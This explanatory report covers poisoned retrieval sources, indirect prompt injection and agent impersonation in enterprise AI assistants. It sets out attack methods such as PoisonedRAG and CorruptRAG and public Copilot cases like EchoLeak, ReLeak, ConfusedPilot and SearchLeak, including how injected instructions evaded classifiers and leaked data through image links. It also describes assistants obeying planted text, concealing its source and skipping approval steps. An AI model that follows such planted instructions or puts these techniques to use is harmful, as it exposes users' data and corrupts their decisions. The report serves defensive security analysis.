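# Poisoned retrieval sources and agent impersonation in enterprise AI systems

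## How enterprise retrieval systems and agents work

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software fetches texts relevant to a question from a collection and gives them to a language model as context for its answer. Facebook's AI research team introduced the method in 2020, according to *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026). It appeals to companies because it lets a general-purpose model draw on documents that were not in its training data, including private and newly written ones. Many companies also let the model act, by giving it tools that send mail or look up a payment and by letting it pass work to other software agents.

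Both extensions let more people influence the system. Someone who can get text into the collection can place or alter a document so that the system gives an answer or takes an action of their choosing. Security researchers call this a poisoned document. In agent impersonation, an attacker poses as an agent that the system trusts, or uses an agent to pose as a trusted user. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that an attacker who works through external content does not need to modify the model or the prompt that the user sees.

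Suppose a furniture maker gives its office staff an assistant that reads the company wiki, the shared files and the current user's mail. An accounts clerk asks which bank account to use when paying the timber supplier, and the assistant answers from the wiki page on suppliers. She then asks whether the supplier has received last month's payment. No company document has the answer, so the assistant passes the question to an agent that the supplier runs.

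### From document to answer

Long before a user asks a question, small programs called connectors periodically copy new and changed items from the company's wiki, file server and mail system. A text extractor converts web pages, slides and PDFs to plain text, and it may keep words that people reading the original never see.

The system then cuts the text into chunks. Mu and colleagues describe a trade-off in which a large chunk can spread the model's attention across several topics, while a small one can split an idea. Chunking also separates a passage from its surroundings. If the supplier page opens with a warning that nobody has verified the details, the warning and the bank account may end up in different chunks, and the model may receive only the account.

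Next, an embedding model converts each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors that are close together. The resulting indexed collection is the document store.

When a question comes in, the retriever scores the stored texts against it and returns the k best. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *PoisonedRAG*, write the store as D = {T₁, …, T_d} and the question as Q. One encoder, f_Q, turns the question into a vector and another, f_T, does the same for a text; some systems use a single encoder for both. The score is

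S(Q, T) = Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(T)),

where Sim is a measure of closeness. A common choice is cosine similarity, the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they stand at right angles. The k texts with the highest scores form the set E(Q; D).

Suppose the clerk's question about the bank account scores 0.82 against the chunk with the supplier's details, 0.79 against an old invoice, 0.74 against an email about a change of bank and 0.31 against the canteen menu. With k = 3, the model receives the details, the invoice and the email. The formula doesn't measure whether a text is true, who wrote it or how old it is. A new text needs only to score above 0.74 to replace the email, even if the store holds millions of other texts, and PoisonedRAG exploits this weakness.

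Production systems are usually more complex. Mu and colleagues describe a second model, the reranker, that compares the candidates with the question more closely and reorders them. They also report that searches combining vectors with full-text matching have become mainstream. These refinements change which texts rank highest, but the systems still rank texts by relevance.

Finally, the application combines the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the retrieved chunks and the clerk's question into a prompt. The model's answer, which Zou and colleagues write as LLM(Q, E(Q; D)), then appears on her screen.

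Research effort is uneven along this path. Of the 64 attack papers that Xu and colleagues selected, 42 focus mainly on planting content before retrieval, but only 4 of their 56 defence papers focus mainly on protecting the integrity of the store at that stage. These counts are weak evidence of how often each attack occurs in the field, because experts chose 132 works from 552 eligible ones and each paper is counted under one primary stage even if it touches several. Still, the gap is wide enough that a different selection would probably not erase it.

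### What permissions restrict

The wiki, the file server and the mail system each keep a list of who may read what. A well-built assistant applies those lists during retrieval and drops every chunk the user could not open herself, so that text cannot reach her answers. If the assistant instead searches everything through a single account with broad access, a user can get the contents of the board's minutes by asking a question.

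Access permissions limit which texts an assistant can retrieve for a user, but not who wrote those texts. If a stranger emails an employee, the employee may read the message, so her assistant may retrieve it. The assistant may also retrieve a wiki page that she can read and any employee can edit. Permission to read a text is not evidence that the text is accurate, and it does not restrict what the model does after reading it.

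Xu and colleagues put access control and the integrity of the store in separate layers of defence. Protecting integrity requires information beyond who may read a text, such as provenance and source trust. Provenance is a record of where a text came from, who changed it and how it arrived. Source trust is a weight or rule that sets how far a system relies on texts from a given source. For example, an approved finance record might count for more than an unsolicited email.

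### Agents, tools and two protocols

An agent here is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. The application gives the model a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it takes. When the model's output requests a tool, ordinary software runs it and adds the result to the context, and the model continues until it produces a final answer. The furniture maker's assistant has tools for searching the store, reading mail and sending mail. The model only produces output such as text. The software around it turns some of that output into actions and holds the credentials.

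An orchestrator is an agent that splits a task and delegates parts of it to other agents or tools. The assistant is an orchestrator when it looks up the invoice number in the shared files and then asks the supplier's agent about the payment.

Two open standards cover most of these connections. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in November 2024, connects a model application to tools and data servers. The furniture maker can put an MCP server in front of its wiki, with one tool to search pages and another to read them, and any application that supports the protocol can use both without custom code. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google announced in April 2025, lets agents find one another and exchange tasks. The assistant reads the supplier's agent card, a machine-readable file that lists an A2A agent's name, skills, address and security requirements, and sends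 a task to that address.

Over MCP, the assistant decides how to do the work and calls a named tool with specified inputs. Over A2A, it sends a request to the supplier's agent, which interprets the request and decides how to carry it out using its own model, tools and documents. The furniture maker normally can't inspect any of these. With both protocols, the returned content usually enters the same context as the wiki chunks.

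### What an attacker can supply

An attacker trying to steal from the furniture maker could edit the supplier page on the wiki to list a false bank account number. The model, working as intended, would then read the page and report that number.

Alternatively, the attacker sends the clerk an email that tells the assistant to forward the supplier's invoices to an outside address. If the model follows this instruction as though the clerk had given it, the attack is an indirect prompt injection. The attacker could also set up an agent under the supplier's name, so that the assistant sends the payment query and any accompanying invoice data to the wrong party. This attack relies on a false identity, and every sentence the false agent sends might be harmless.

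These attacks should be kept distinct because a check against one can be useless against the others. A filter for commands would miss the altered wiki page, which contains none and resembles any other supplier page. Zou and colleagues count this as an advantage of planted statements, citing earlier studies in which detectors caught injected instructions with few false alarms. Whether those detectors would still work against an attacker who writes to evade them is a separate question. Comparing the wiki page with a signed contract could expose the false account number, but would not identify a false agent. Proof that an agent belongs to the supplier does not help if that agent repeats something from a poisoned document in its own store.

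Planted instructions work as an attack because a language model receives data and commands in a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments it reads and writes. The system prompt, the clerk's question, the wiki chunks and the tool results all arrive in that sequence. Developers put markers between the parts and train models to prioritize the developer's and the user's instructions over anything in retrieved text. This training makes a model less likely to follow a planted instruction, but the model can still follow one.

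With a parameterised query, a database fixes the structure of the command before it handles the customer's data, so it treats a command inside a customer's name as part of the name. A language model has no equivalent step. It has to interpret an email to summarise it, and interpreting the email can lead the model to act on a request in it.

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems, includes two that rely on this weakness. An attacker can discover which special characters an application uses to separate retrieved text from the user's prompt, and later use them to confuse the model. An attacker can also write a passage inside an ordinary document that the model treats as a separate search result, possibly with a forged title, author and date. Labels that reach the model as text are therefore weak evidence of a passage's source.

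### Acting on someone else's authority

Authentication is checking who or what is making a request. Authorisation is deciding what an authenticated party may do. The clerk authenticates when she logs in. The accounts system then authorises her to view supplier records, but might block her from changing a bank account without a colleague's approval.

Delegation is passing some of a user's or agent's authority to another agent. The clerk delegates when she lets the assistant read her mail. This typically works through a token, a string of characters that the mail system accepts in place of her password and that can limit what the assistant may access and for how long. When the assistant contacts the supplier's agent, the supplier's side has to decide whether to give payment information to a program that claims to act for a clerk at another firm.

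A confused deputy is a program that is tricked into using its legitimate authority on behalf of a party that lacks that authority. The computer scientist Norm Hardy named the problem in 1988, describing a compiler that had permission to write to a directory where the system kept its billing records. A user without that permission specified the billing file as the destination for the compiler's debugging output, and the compiler overwrote it.

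The furniture maker's assistant can be tricked in the same way. It can open the supplier's invoices, which the sender of the hostile email cannot. If the planted instruction works, the file server receives a properly authenticated request from a program authorized to make it, and no password has leaked. The damage depends on how much authority the assistant has, and MITRE notes that AI agents commonly have more permissions than standard user accounts.

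OWASP, a non-profit foundation that ranks software risks, covers these attacks in two lists. Its 2026 list for language-model applications ranks prompt injection first, data and model poisoning fifth, and vector and embedding weaknesses ninth, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*. Its separate list for agents includes identity and privilege abuse, memory and context poisoning, and insecure communication between agents (OWASP, 2025). MITRE's July 2026 release has an entry for RAG poisoning, which covers both false information and injected instructions, and another for poisoned data that an agent reads through its tools. A third entry covers impersonation, defined as posing as a trusted person or organisation.

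### Two measures

The usual measure of an attack is its attack success rate, the share of targeted questions or tasks on which the system does what the attacker wanted. In the setting of Zou and colleagues, the attacker picks M questions Q₁, …, Q_M, chooses a wanted answer Rᵢ for each, and adds a set G of texts to the store. The attack success rate is then

ASR = (1/M) · Σᵢ I(LLM(Qᵢ, E(Qᵢ; D ∪ G)) = Rᵢ),

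where D ∪ G is the store with the planted texts in it, and I counts 1 for a question that gets the wanted answer and 0 for one that does not.

The formula assumes that G is already in the store. A rate of 90% means that 90 of every 100 targeted questions get a wrong answer once the attacker has placed the texts. It does not measure the chance that an attack on a given company succeeds, which also depends on how hard the texts are to place. Placing a text may only require an email to the clerk, or it may require write access to a locked finance folder.

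A defence could bring the attack success rate to zero by blocking every document, so its false-positive rate, the share of harmless items it wrongly flags or blocks, also matters. Even a low rate can create a lot of work, because harmless documents vastly outnumber hostile ones. Suppose the furniture maker's connectors bring in 10,000 documents a day and one is poisoned. A filter that catches it but has a false-positive rate of 1% also flags about 100 harmless documents, and someone has to check them all to find the poisoned one.

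## How hostile text enters a company's document store

Connectors copy whatever appears in the sources they monitor, so anyone who can add text to one of those sources can add it to the document store. The furniture maker's wiki, shared files and mail each have their own rules about who may add text. Where the assistant enforces access permissions, a planted text can influence only people who are allowed to read it. A stranger can put text in one clerk's mailbox by sending an email, but needs an employee's login to edit a wiki page that the whole staff can read.

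### Public pages and wikis

Anyone can publish a web page, and nobody checks it before an assistant with web search reads it. If the page ranks well enough for the search engine to return it, it can reach people at any company who ask a related question. Zou and colleagues list fake news posts, malicious websites and Wikipedia edits as ways to get hostile text into a document store built from the internet. Almost anyone can change most Wikipedia articles, and volunteers undo bad edits afterwards.

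One argument that the Wikipedia route is practical relies on an estimate from *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (2023), by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. The estimate concerns the copies that AI developers download to train models, which Wikipedia publishes at regular intervals. The copying software goes through the articles in a fairly predictable order, so an attacker can estimate when it will reach a given article and make a false edit just before. A volunteer may undo the edit soon afterwards, but the published copy keeps it. Carlini and colleagues based their figure, which they consider conservative, on how precisely an attacker can predict the copying time and how quickly editors revert bad changes.

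The estimate therefore measures how many articles an attacker could corrupt in a downloaded copy, not how many are false today or how often a false one changes an assistant's answer. It applies most directly to a company that loads a published copy into its own store, because a connector that reads live pages would pick up the volunteer's correction on its next visit.

Zou and colleagues argue that editing a few Wikipedia documents would be enough, since their attack needs only a few short texts. That is plausible for questions that an encyclopedia might answer. An attacker who wants to change the answer to the clerk's question about the timber supplier's bank account needs a source closer to the company, because an encyclopedia wouldn't cover it.

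Hostile text can enter through the company's own wiki. In many firms any employee can edit most pages, and edits go live without approval. The wiki records who made each edit, which deters some insiders, but nobody checks the record until someone notices the change. Until then, the AI assistant can repeat the altered page to everyone who has permission to read it.

### Inbound mail

An attacker needs only an employee's address to get text into that employee's mailbox. Spam and malware filters check incoming messages, but they have little to detect in a plain message with no attachment. Unless the message goes to a shared mailbox or a mailing list, it can influence only the recipient's assistant. That can be enough for the attacker, because the assistant can usually read everything the recipient can.

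Most of the public demonstrations involve Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. In *Living off Microsoft Copilot*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference, Bargury (2024) showed that Copilot read messages from outside the company without distinguishing them from internal ones. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw from February 2024, in which a phishing email made Copilot search the inbox and hide what it found in a link as invisible characters. The data left the company only if the user clicked the link. Microsoft fixed the flaw that July.

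The EchoLeak attack on Copilot worked without a click from the victim, and the attacker needed no account at the company. Researchers at the security company Aim Security found the flaw, which is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public register of software flaws. Reddy and Gujral explain in *EchoLeak* (2025) that the attacker had to get an email delivered to an employee who used Copilot, and the employee later had to ask Copilot something that made it retrieve the email.

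The attacker could not know what the employee would ask. According to the software developer Simon Willison, the researchers therefore filled the email with passages on topics employees often ask about, such as onboarding and leave of absence, and put the hostile instructions after each one. The system could then retrieve the email for many questions.

The email also had to pass a classifier that Microsoft had trained to detect injected instructions. The researchers worded the instructions as a routine request to the human recipient, and the classifier missed them. Copilot then collected sensitive details from its context and wrote them into the web address of an image in its answer. The user's application loaded the image automatically, which sent the details to the attacker through a Microsoft Teams service that the security policy allowed. The email had told Copilot not to mention the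 email, so the answer gave no sign of where the instructions had come from.

Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

Microsoft's repairs did not close the mail route. In December 2026 the same research team, by then part of Cato Networks, published three more attacks on Copilot under the name ReLeak. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that all three began with an email that Microsoft's injection defences failed to stop. The attacks differed in how the data got out:

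- Bing, Microsoft's search engine, fetched an image whose address contained the data.
- Copilot created a file with a hostile link in it, and Microsoft's own background software opened the link.
- Code that Copilot ran in an isolated environment got around the limits on network access.

Each exit worked independently of the others, so closing one would have left the attacker two.

Controls on outgoing data would also miss some attacks by mail, because an attacker may only want to mislead the reader. iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm* describes three ways the Norwegian data scientist Håkon Måløy found to manipulate Copilot in Outlook with hidden instructions in an outside email. Two of them send nothing outside the company. Copilot could shift meeting times in a daily summary, and a forged tool result in the email could make it report that the company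 was under cyberattack. In the third, Copilot could put internal material into a reply addressed to the attacker.

STAR Labs' *Outlook Copilot Tampering Vulnerability* (2026) rates this flaw, CVE-2026-55145, 6.3 for severity and lists user interaction as a requirement. An official fix exists, but Microsoft Security Response Center's *CVE-2026-55145 Outlook Copilot Tampering Vulnerability* (2026) states that customers must take action themselves. iTnews explains that the fix depends on a setting in Exchange Online, Microsoft's mail service, that flags messages from external senders. A company that has left this setting off may still be exposed.

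Protection can also vary within one product. The security company Permiso appended hostile text to emails and found that Copilot's behaviour depended on whether the user asked for a summary through Outlook's summarise button, the Copilot side panel or Teams. In some cases the summary included a convincing but false security alert. Permiso is concerned that users trust the alert more because it appears in the assistant's own window.

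In July 2026 Microsoft (2026) added a check for injected instructions to Defender for Office 365, its mail security product. It quarantines messages flagged with high confidence and is on by default for customers with the Plan 2 or Microsoft 365 E5 licence. Like any filter for commands, it is not meant to catch false statements, such as a wrong bank account number.

### Shared files, tickets and insiders

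Shared storage usually requires an employee's account, and the main check is the access list chosen by the person sharing the file. An employee, or anyone with an employee's stolen password, can share a document with the whole sales department and make it available to every AI assistant in that department.

In *ConfusedPilot*, RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues (2024) tested this route on Copilot and SharePoint, Microsoft's system for shared documents. Their attacker is a junior saleswoman who wants to mislead a director about regional sales. She can create a document and share it with him, and does not need access to his other files.

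Her first attempt failed. She shared a report with false figures, but Copilot gave the director both her version and the genuine one, with links to each, so he could see that they conflicted. She then added a sentence claiming that her report overrode all others, and Copilot presented only her figures. The sentence worked at the start, middle or end of the report. She also got Copilot to leave out the link to her document by adding another sentence that cited privacy.

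The planted report took effect only after Copilot had indexed it. With 100 genuine documents on the topic and one planted document, the answer changed after 74 seconds. With 500 genuine documents and 50 planted ones, the change took 406 seconds. When the attacker had access to only half of the 500 genuine documents, the delay rose to 615 seconds.

Copilot also kept using a planted document's contents for about 42 seconds after the researchers deleted it. When they removed only the false text and kept the file, Copilot kept using that text for about 74 seconds. For genuine documents, the times were 164 and 183 seconds. During these delays, Copilot could cite a link that no longer opened, so the director would see the claim but could not check its source.

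These windows are short and describe one product in 2024, but any assistant that searches a periodically updated index can have the same problem. If the index updates once a day, a deleted document could stay in it for most of a day. Updating the index also doesn't correct reports that colleagues have already written from the false figures. A company that finds a poisoned document therefore has to check when the index last changed and who used the document before then.

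Support tickets are stored internally but contain text written by outsiders. If a customer fills in the furniture maker's complaints form, the text goes into a system that staff treat as their own. An employee normally reads the ticket to answer it, but the connector may copy it first. If the company indexes its tickets for all staff, a complaint can reach people who have never dealt with customers.

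### Words that a human reviewer cannot see

Some companies have a person approve documents before the system indexes them. The reviewer sees the page as displayed on screen, but the text extractor reads the characters stored in the file and often discards their colour, size and position because the model needs only the words. White text on a white background and text too small to read then come out as ordinary text. Depending on the extractor, so can speaker notes, comments, hidden spreadsheet columns and the image descriptions that web pages include for blind readers. If the formatting is discarded, nothing in the resulting chunk shows that the reviewer could not have seen these words.

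*Context Collapse, Part 3* (Måløy, 2026), published after 144 days of coordination with Microsoft, demonstrates the problem in Copilot for Word, which drafts and edits documents. Måløy found that Word removes colour and font size before it passes text to the model (The Hacker News, *Microsoft Copilot for Word Can Copy Hidden Prompts Into New Documents*, 2026). He put hidden instructions in a market analysis and stored it in OneDrive, Microsoft's personal file storage. When he asked for a quarterly report, Copilot found the analysis by itself, in a different folder from the other sources, and halved every financial figure in the draft. The instructions also made Copilot copy them into the new file, so they could spread.

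Microsoft first blocked Måløy's original wording and later moved the feature to a newer model. Måløy said reworded instructions worked the day after that upgrade. The Hacker News notes that the attack still works only if someone starts a drafting or editing task with the hostile file among the sources.

A company could give the model roughly what a person sees by converting each page to an image and recognising the text in it. This is slower, introduces recognition errors, and discards image descriptions that may be useful. It also doesn't keep out hostile text in plain view, such as the saleswoman's false report or the EchoLeak email, whose instructions looked like ordinary business correspondence.

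### Third-party feeds and skill files

Companies also subscribe to outside text, such as market news, supplier catalogues and newsletters. The publisher can write to the feed, and so can anyone who breaks into the publisher's systems or gets an article accepted. The company may vet the publisher when it signs the contract, but new items usually arrive without individual review. They then reach everyone whose assistant can search the feed.

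Employees can connect such sources without telling anyone. *When Your AI Assistant Follows the Wrong Instructions* (Heil, 2026) covers a conference talk on attacks against Copilot Cowork, a Microsoft agent that carries out tasks across a user's files, mail and messages. It opens with a finance chief who has Cowork summarise newsletters from a private Gmail account every morning, without the IT department's knowledge. The newsletters bypass the employer's mail filter, yet the agent that reads them also has access to company files.

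Cowork can also load skills, which are files of written instructions for particular tasks that a user writes or downloads. PromptArmor, a security company, explains that Cowork loads custom skills from the user's OneDrive. Administrators have little oversight of these files, so the main check is whether the user reads them before saving them. A poisoned skill affects only users who have it, but it can take effect each time the agent uses it.

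PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes a test of an 81-line skill in which five lines contained hostile instructions. The user uploaded the skill and asked Cowork to review the week's work. Cowork collected links that let anyone download the user's recent files, and put the links in a Teams message to the user. When the user opened the message, Teams loaded images from the attacker's site and included the links in the image requests. Cowork normally asks for approval before it sends a message, but it skipped this step because the recipient was the user.

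The attack worked in all five trials, but that is a small sample. An attack that succeeds 80% of the time would work five times in a row about a third of the time. PromptArmor also ran the same instructions with Cowork set to Claude Opus 4.7, the more advanced of the two models that Cowork's automatic mode chose between. Opus 4.7 searched more thoroughly and exposed more files.

Skills are particularly difficult for defences that train models to ignore instructions in documents. The agent is supposed to follow the instructions in a skill, so five hostile lines among 76 useful ones don't stand out just because they are commands. PromptArmor warns that scheduled tasks add to the risk because they can run the skill every week with nobody watching.

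### SearchLeak arrived through a link

An attacker can sometimes steal from a company's document store without adding anything to it. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes one such attack, which Taler's team at the security company Varonis developed against Copilot's enterprise search. The victim had to click a link to a genuine microsoft.com address. The link contained the attacker's search request, and Copilot ran it as though the victim had typed it.

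SC Media's *SearchLeak vulnerability allows data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise* describes the rest of the attack. Copilot searched the victim's mail or files and wrote the results into an image address. The browser requested that address while the answer was still appearing, and Bing then fetched it, which delivered the data to the attacker. The Next Web reports that Microsoft rated the flaw, CVE-2026-42824, critical on its own scale, although the flaw's numerical score was only 6.5. Microsoft has fixed it, and customers did not need to do anything.

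A scan of the document store would have found nothing wrong, because every document in it was genuine. Training the model to prioritize the user's instructions over those in documents would not have helped either, because the hostile request arrived as the user's own. Controlling outgoing requests would have been more useful. One of the ReLeak attacks, which started with an email, also sent the data out through Bing.

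### Demonstrations and real use

The table shows how much the public accounts establish about the attacks that begin with a planted text.

| Attack | Way in | Trials | Microsoft's response | Known exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConfusedPilot (RoyChowdhury and colleagues) | Shared file | Timings but no success rate | None reported | None reported |
| EchoLeak (Reddy and Gujral) | Email | Not stated | Server-side fix in May 2025 | No evidence of any |
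| Outlook Copilot flaw (iTnews, STAR Labs) | Email | Not stated | Fix that depends on a customer setting | None known |
| ReLeak (Infosecurity Magazine) | Email | Not stated | Patches from September to November 2026 | Cato knew of no affected customers |
| Copilot Cowork (PromptArmor) | Skill file | 5 successes in 5 | None reported | None reported |

Researchers carried out all of these attacks and reported no victims. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, but "real-world" here describes the product, which thousands of companies were using. The demonstrations show that the attacks worked on commercial systems with their defences switched on. They give little indication of how often an attack would succeed, because only PromptArmor reported how many trials it ran.

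A company could easily miss some of these attacks, so the lack of known victims is only partly reassuring. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* discusses ShadowLeak, an attack in which a hidden instruction in an email made ChatGPT's research agent send data from a Gmail inbox to an outside address. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's company might find no trace of it in its own network logs. OpenAI had fixed the flaw by early August 2025, and there was no public evidence of victims in that case either.

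False statements are even harder to count. If an altered wiki page leads the clerk to pay the wrong account, the furniture maker will probably record a payment fraud or a clerical error. The company would learn that the assistant was involved only if it had logged which texts the assistant retrieved that day.

People have planted hidden instructions outside the laboratory when it was easy and they stood to gain. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei reported finding 17 research preprints with concealed prompts telling AI systems to review the papers favourably. The authors needed no access to anyone else's systems because they put the prompts in their own papers. Job applicants and suppliers bidding for a contract are in a similar position, since the company asks them for documents and may have an AI assistant read them.

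## How a planted document changes an answer

A text in the document store can change an answer only if it reaches the model and then affects what the model writes. Zou and colleagues designed PoisonedRAG to write hostile texts that do both. Their attacker wants a particular wrong answer to a particular question, such as a false account number when a clerk asks how to pay a supplier. The attacker can add a few texts to the store, but can't read its existing texts and can't query or inspect the model.

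### The attack as an optimisation problem

The attacker looks for the set of planted texts G, with N texts for each target question Qᵢ, that gives the highest attack success rate (ASR):

maximise ASR over G,

subject to: E(Qᵢ; D ∪ G) contains the k texts in D ∪ G that score highest for Qᵢ.

To solve the problem directly, the attacker would have to work out how each change of wording alters the model's answer. That takes access to the model's parameters, which many developers keep secret, and a lot of computation even when the parameters are public. Zou and colleagues therefore derived two simpler conditions that each planted text P should meet.

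The model receives only the k texts that the retriever ranks highest, so P must be among them. This retrieval condition requires P's vector to be close to the question's vector.

The generation condition, which comes from the success rate, requires the model to produce the wrong answer R when P is in its context. The attacker doesn't know which other texts the retriever will return, so Zou and colleagues use a version the attacker can test, in which the model must produce R when P is the only text it receives. They reason that such a text is also more likely to work alongside other texts. This is an assumption about how models handle disagreement between texts, and most of the later dispute over the attack concerns it.

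The two conditions can conflict. A text that merely repeats the question would score very highly, but it contains no answer. A convincing passage about the supplier's new bank might score too low to reach the model. PoisonedRAG therefore joins two parts,

P = P_ret ⊕ P_gen,

where ⊕ means placing one text after the other. P_ret secures the retrieval and P_gen supplies the false answer.

### Writing the two parts

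The attacker has a language model write P_gen, a passage of about 30 words that presents the wrong answer as fact. This model can be different from the one the company uses. The attacker then gives the model the question with only that passage as context, and asks for a new passage if the model doesn't give the wrong answer. On average this took between 1.2 and 2.7 queries per passage, depending on the set of questions.

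P_ret depends on what the attacker knows about the retriever. In the black-box variant the attacker knows nothing about it, and relies on the fact that no text resembles a question more than the question itself. P_ret is then simply the question. In the white-box variant the attacker has a copy of the retriever, which is realistic when a company uses a published embedding model. Software starts from the question and swaps words to find

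P_ret = argmax over X of Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(X ⊕ P_gen)),

the opening X that brings the whole text closest to the question. This takes about 26 seconds per text, and the swaps can make the wording less natural.

The attacker doesn't need to guess the exact words an employee will use. When Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 rephrase the questions after planting the texts, the black-box success rate on one set of questions fell only from 97% to 87%.

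### A planted text with k = 3

Suppose the clerk's assistant retrieves three texts, and the three best genuine ones all give the supplier's correct account number. The attacker's passage with the false number scores 0.70 on its own, too low to reach the model, but 0.90 with the question placed in front of it. These scores are invented.

| Place | Genuine store | One planted text | Three planted texts |
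|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Supplier details, 0.82 | Planted text, 0.90 | Planted text, 0.90 |
| 2 | Invoice, 0.79 | Supplier details, 0.82 | Planted text, 0.88 |
| 3 | Email about the bank, 0.74 | Invoice, 0.79 | Planted text, 0.87 |

One planted text pushes out the email, leaving the model with two texts that give the correct number and one that gives the false number. The model then has to choose between the numbers or report the conflict. Three planted texts push out all the genuine ones. Even a model that weighs evidence carefully would then give the false number, because nothing in its context contradicts it.

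### Results with five planted texts

Zou and colleagues tested the attack on three public collections of questions, each with its own document store. Natural Questions has 2,681,468 texts from Wikipedia, HotpotQA has 5,233,329, also from Wikipedia, and MS-MARCO has 8,841,823 from the web. They drew 100 questions with short factual answers from each collection and used GPT-4 to generate a wrong answer for each question. They planted five texts per question, and the retriever returned five.

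With Google's PaLM 2 as the answering model, the black-box attack succeeded on 97% of the Natural Questions targets, 99% for HotpotQA and 91% for MS-MARCO. Across eight models, including GPT-4 and several small open ones, its success rates ranged from 88% to 99%. The white-box attack, which uses knowledge of the retriever, had rates from 74% to 99%, some of them lower than the corresponding black-box rates. Zou and colleagues suspect that the word swaps slightly damaged the meaning of the texts, and that a question at the start of a text may also help to persuade the model.

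In these rates, an attack counts as successful if the wrong answer appears anywhere in the response, even if the response mentions it only to reject it. When the researchers read the responses instead, the black-box rate for GPT-4 on Natural Questions fell from 97% to 92%, so this method overstates the attack's success somewhat.

The size of the store made little difference. Five texts planted among about 21 million Wikipedia texts still produced the wrong answer to 95% of the Natural Questions targets. Size alone therefore does not protect a large company archive.

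The system retrieved a text planted in the black-box attack for only 0.3% of 1,000 other questions, and none of the answers changed. The furniture maker's staff could use the assistant all day without noticing a problem, unless someone asked about the supplier's account.

Two more elaborate designs reduced the success rate but did not stop the attack. Self-RAG trains the model to judge retrieved texts and its own answers, and CRAG adds a component that grades the texts before the model uses them. On Natural Questions, the black-box attack succeeded against them 77% and 78% of the time. Zou and colleagues explain that both designs favour relevant texts, which include the planted ones. An agent that could search repeatedly before answering gave the wrong answer to 72% of the targeted questions from Natural Questions, 58% from HotpotQA and 52% from MS-MARCO.

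Zou and colleagues also planted each part of the text alone to check that both were needed. On Natural Questions, the question alone succeeded 3% of the time. The false passage alone succeeded 69% of the time, although the retriever returned only about half of the planted passages. On HotpotQA, the false passage alone succeeded every time. A false statement on the right subject can therefore reach the model without any technical preparation if few other texts compete with it.

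### Five texts for five places

These tests planted five texts for each question (N = 5) and retrieved five texts to answer it (k = 5). Since the retriever returned nearly all the planted texts, the model usually received no genuine evidence. Korn (2026) objects in *Architecture Matters* that such a test shows whether a model follows its context, not whether it can reason about conflicting sources.

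The ablations, experiments that vary one setting at a time, support this objection. The success rate rose with the number of planted texts (N) until N reached the number of texts retrieved (k), then stayed level. When Zou and colleagues kept N at five and raised k, the success rate fell because the additional retrieved texts were genuine. At k = 50, when about a tenth of the retrieved texts were planted, the black-box attack still succeeded on 41% of the HotpotQA questions.

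They also fixed the number of planted texts among the five that PaLM 2 received. The table gives the black-box success rates.

| Planted texts among the five | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

The 97% headline figure therefore applies to an attacker who controls almost the whole context. With one planted text alongside four others, the attack still worked about half the time. That is a high rate, but the other four texts did not necessarily support the true answer. In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to rate the relevance of the five texts that a normal system retrieved for each of 50 Natural Questions queries. For most of the queries, it rated fewer than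 three as relevant.

A company's own files may contain even fewer documents that contradict a planted one. Wikipedia covers a well-known fact in several articles, but the timber supplier's account number might appear on only one wiki page and a few invoices. The limit of one text in these studies is also less strict than it sounds, because it applies to retrievable texts, not files. The assistant's software splits long documents into chunks, so it could retrieve several chunks of a single planted report at once.

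### Attacking the credibility of the true sources

Zhang and colleagues consider five planted texts per question impractical, because that many are harder to place and more likely to be noticed. Their attack, CorruptRAG, uses one. The text still has two parts, and the first again uses the question to get the text retrieved. The second part now mentions the true answer, calls it outdated, and presents the attacker's answer as the latest information.

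A planted document can give the model a reason to discount the genuine texts. Suppose a planted notice in the clerk's assistant's search results states that the supplier has changed banks and that older documents still show the former account. The model then finds the former account on the wiki page and the invoices, which is consistent with the notice. Those genuine texts now look outdated, and retrieving more of them doesn't refute the notice. The saleswoman in the ConfusedPilot test used a cruder version of this method when she added a sentence claiming that her report overrode all others.

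CorruptRAG has two variants. One fills in a fixed template, and the other has a language model rewrite the template as ordinary prose so that the false claim can also affect related questions. Both require the attacker to know the true answer, which Zhang and colleagues expect the attacker to get by asking the system first. An outsider couldn't question the furniture maker's assistant, but would find the supplier's account number on any of the supplier's invoices.

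The two variants succeeded 85% to 97% of the time on Natural Questions, with one planted text among five, against four OpenAI models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o. Black-box PoisonedRAG, limited to one planted text, succeeded 52% to 69% of the time against the same models. The retriever returned nearly every planted text from both attacks, so most of the gap must come from how the claim was worded.

CorruptRAG was also less affected by additional genuine texts. Its success rate stayed similar when Zhang and colleagues raised the number of retrieved texts from 5 to 30. In another test, giving the model additional correct knowledge cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 69% to 14% but left both CorruptRAG variants at about 80%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the effect to language models' tendency to give more weight to recent information.

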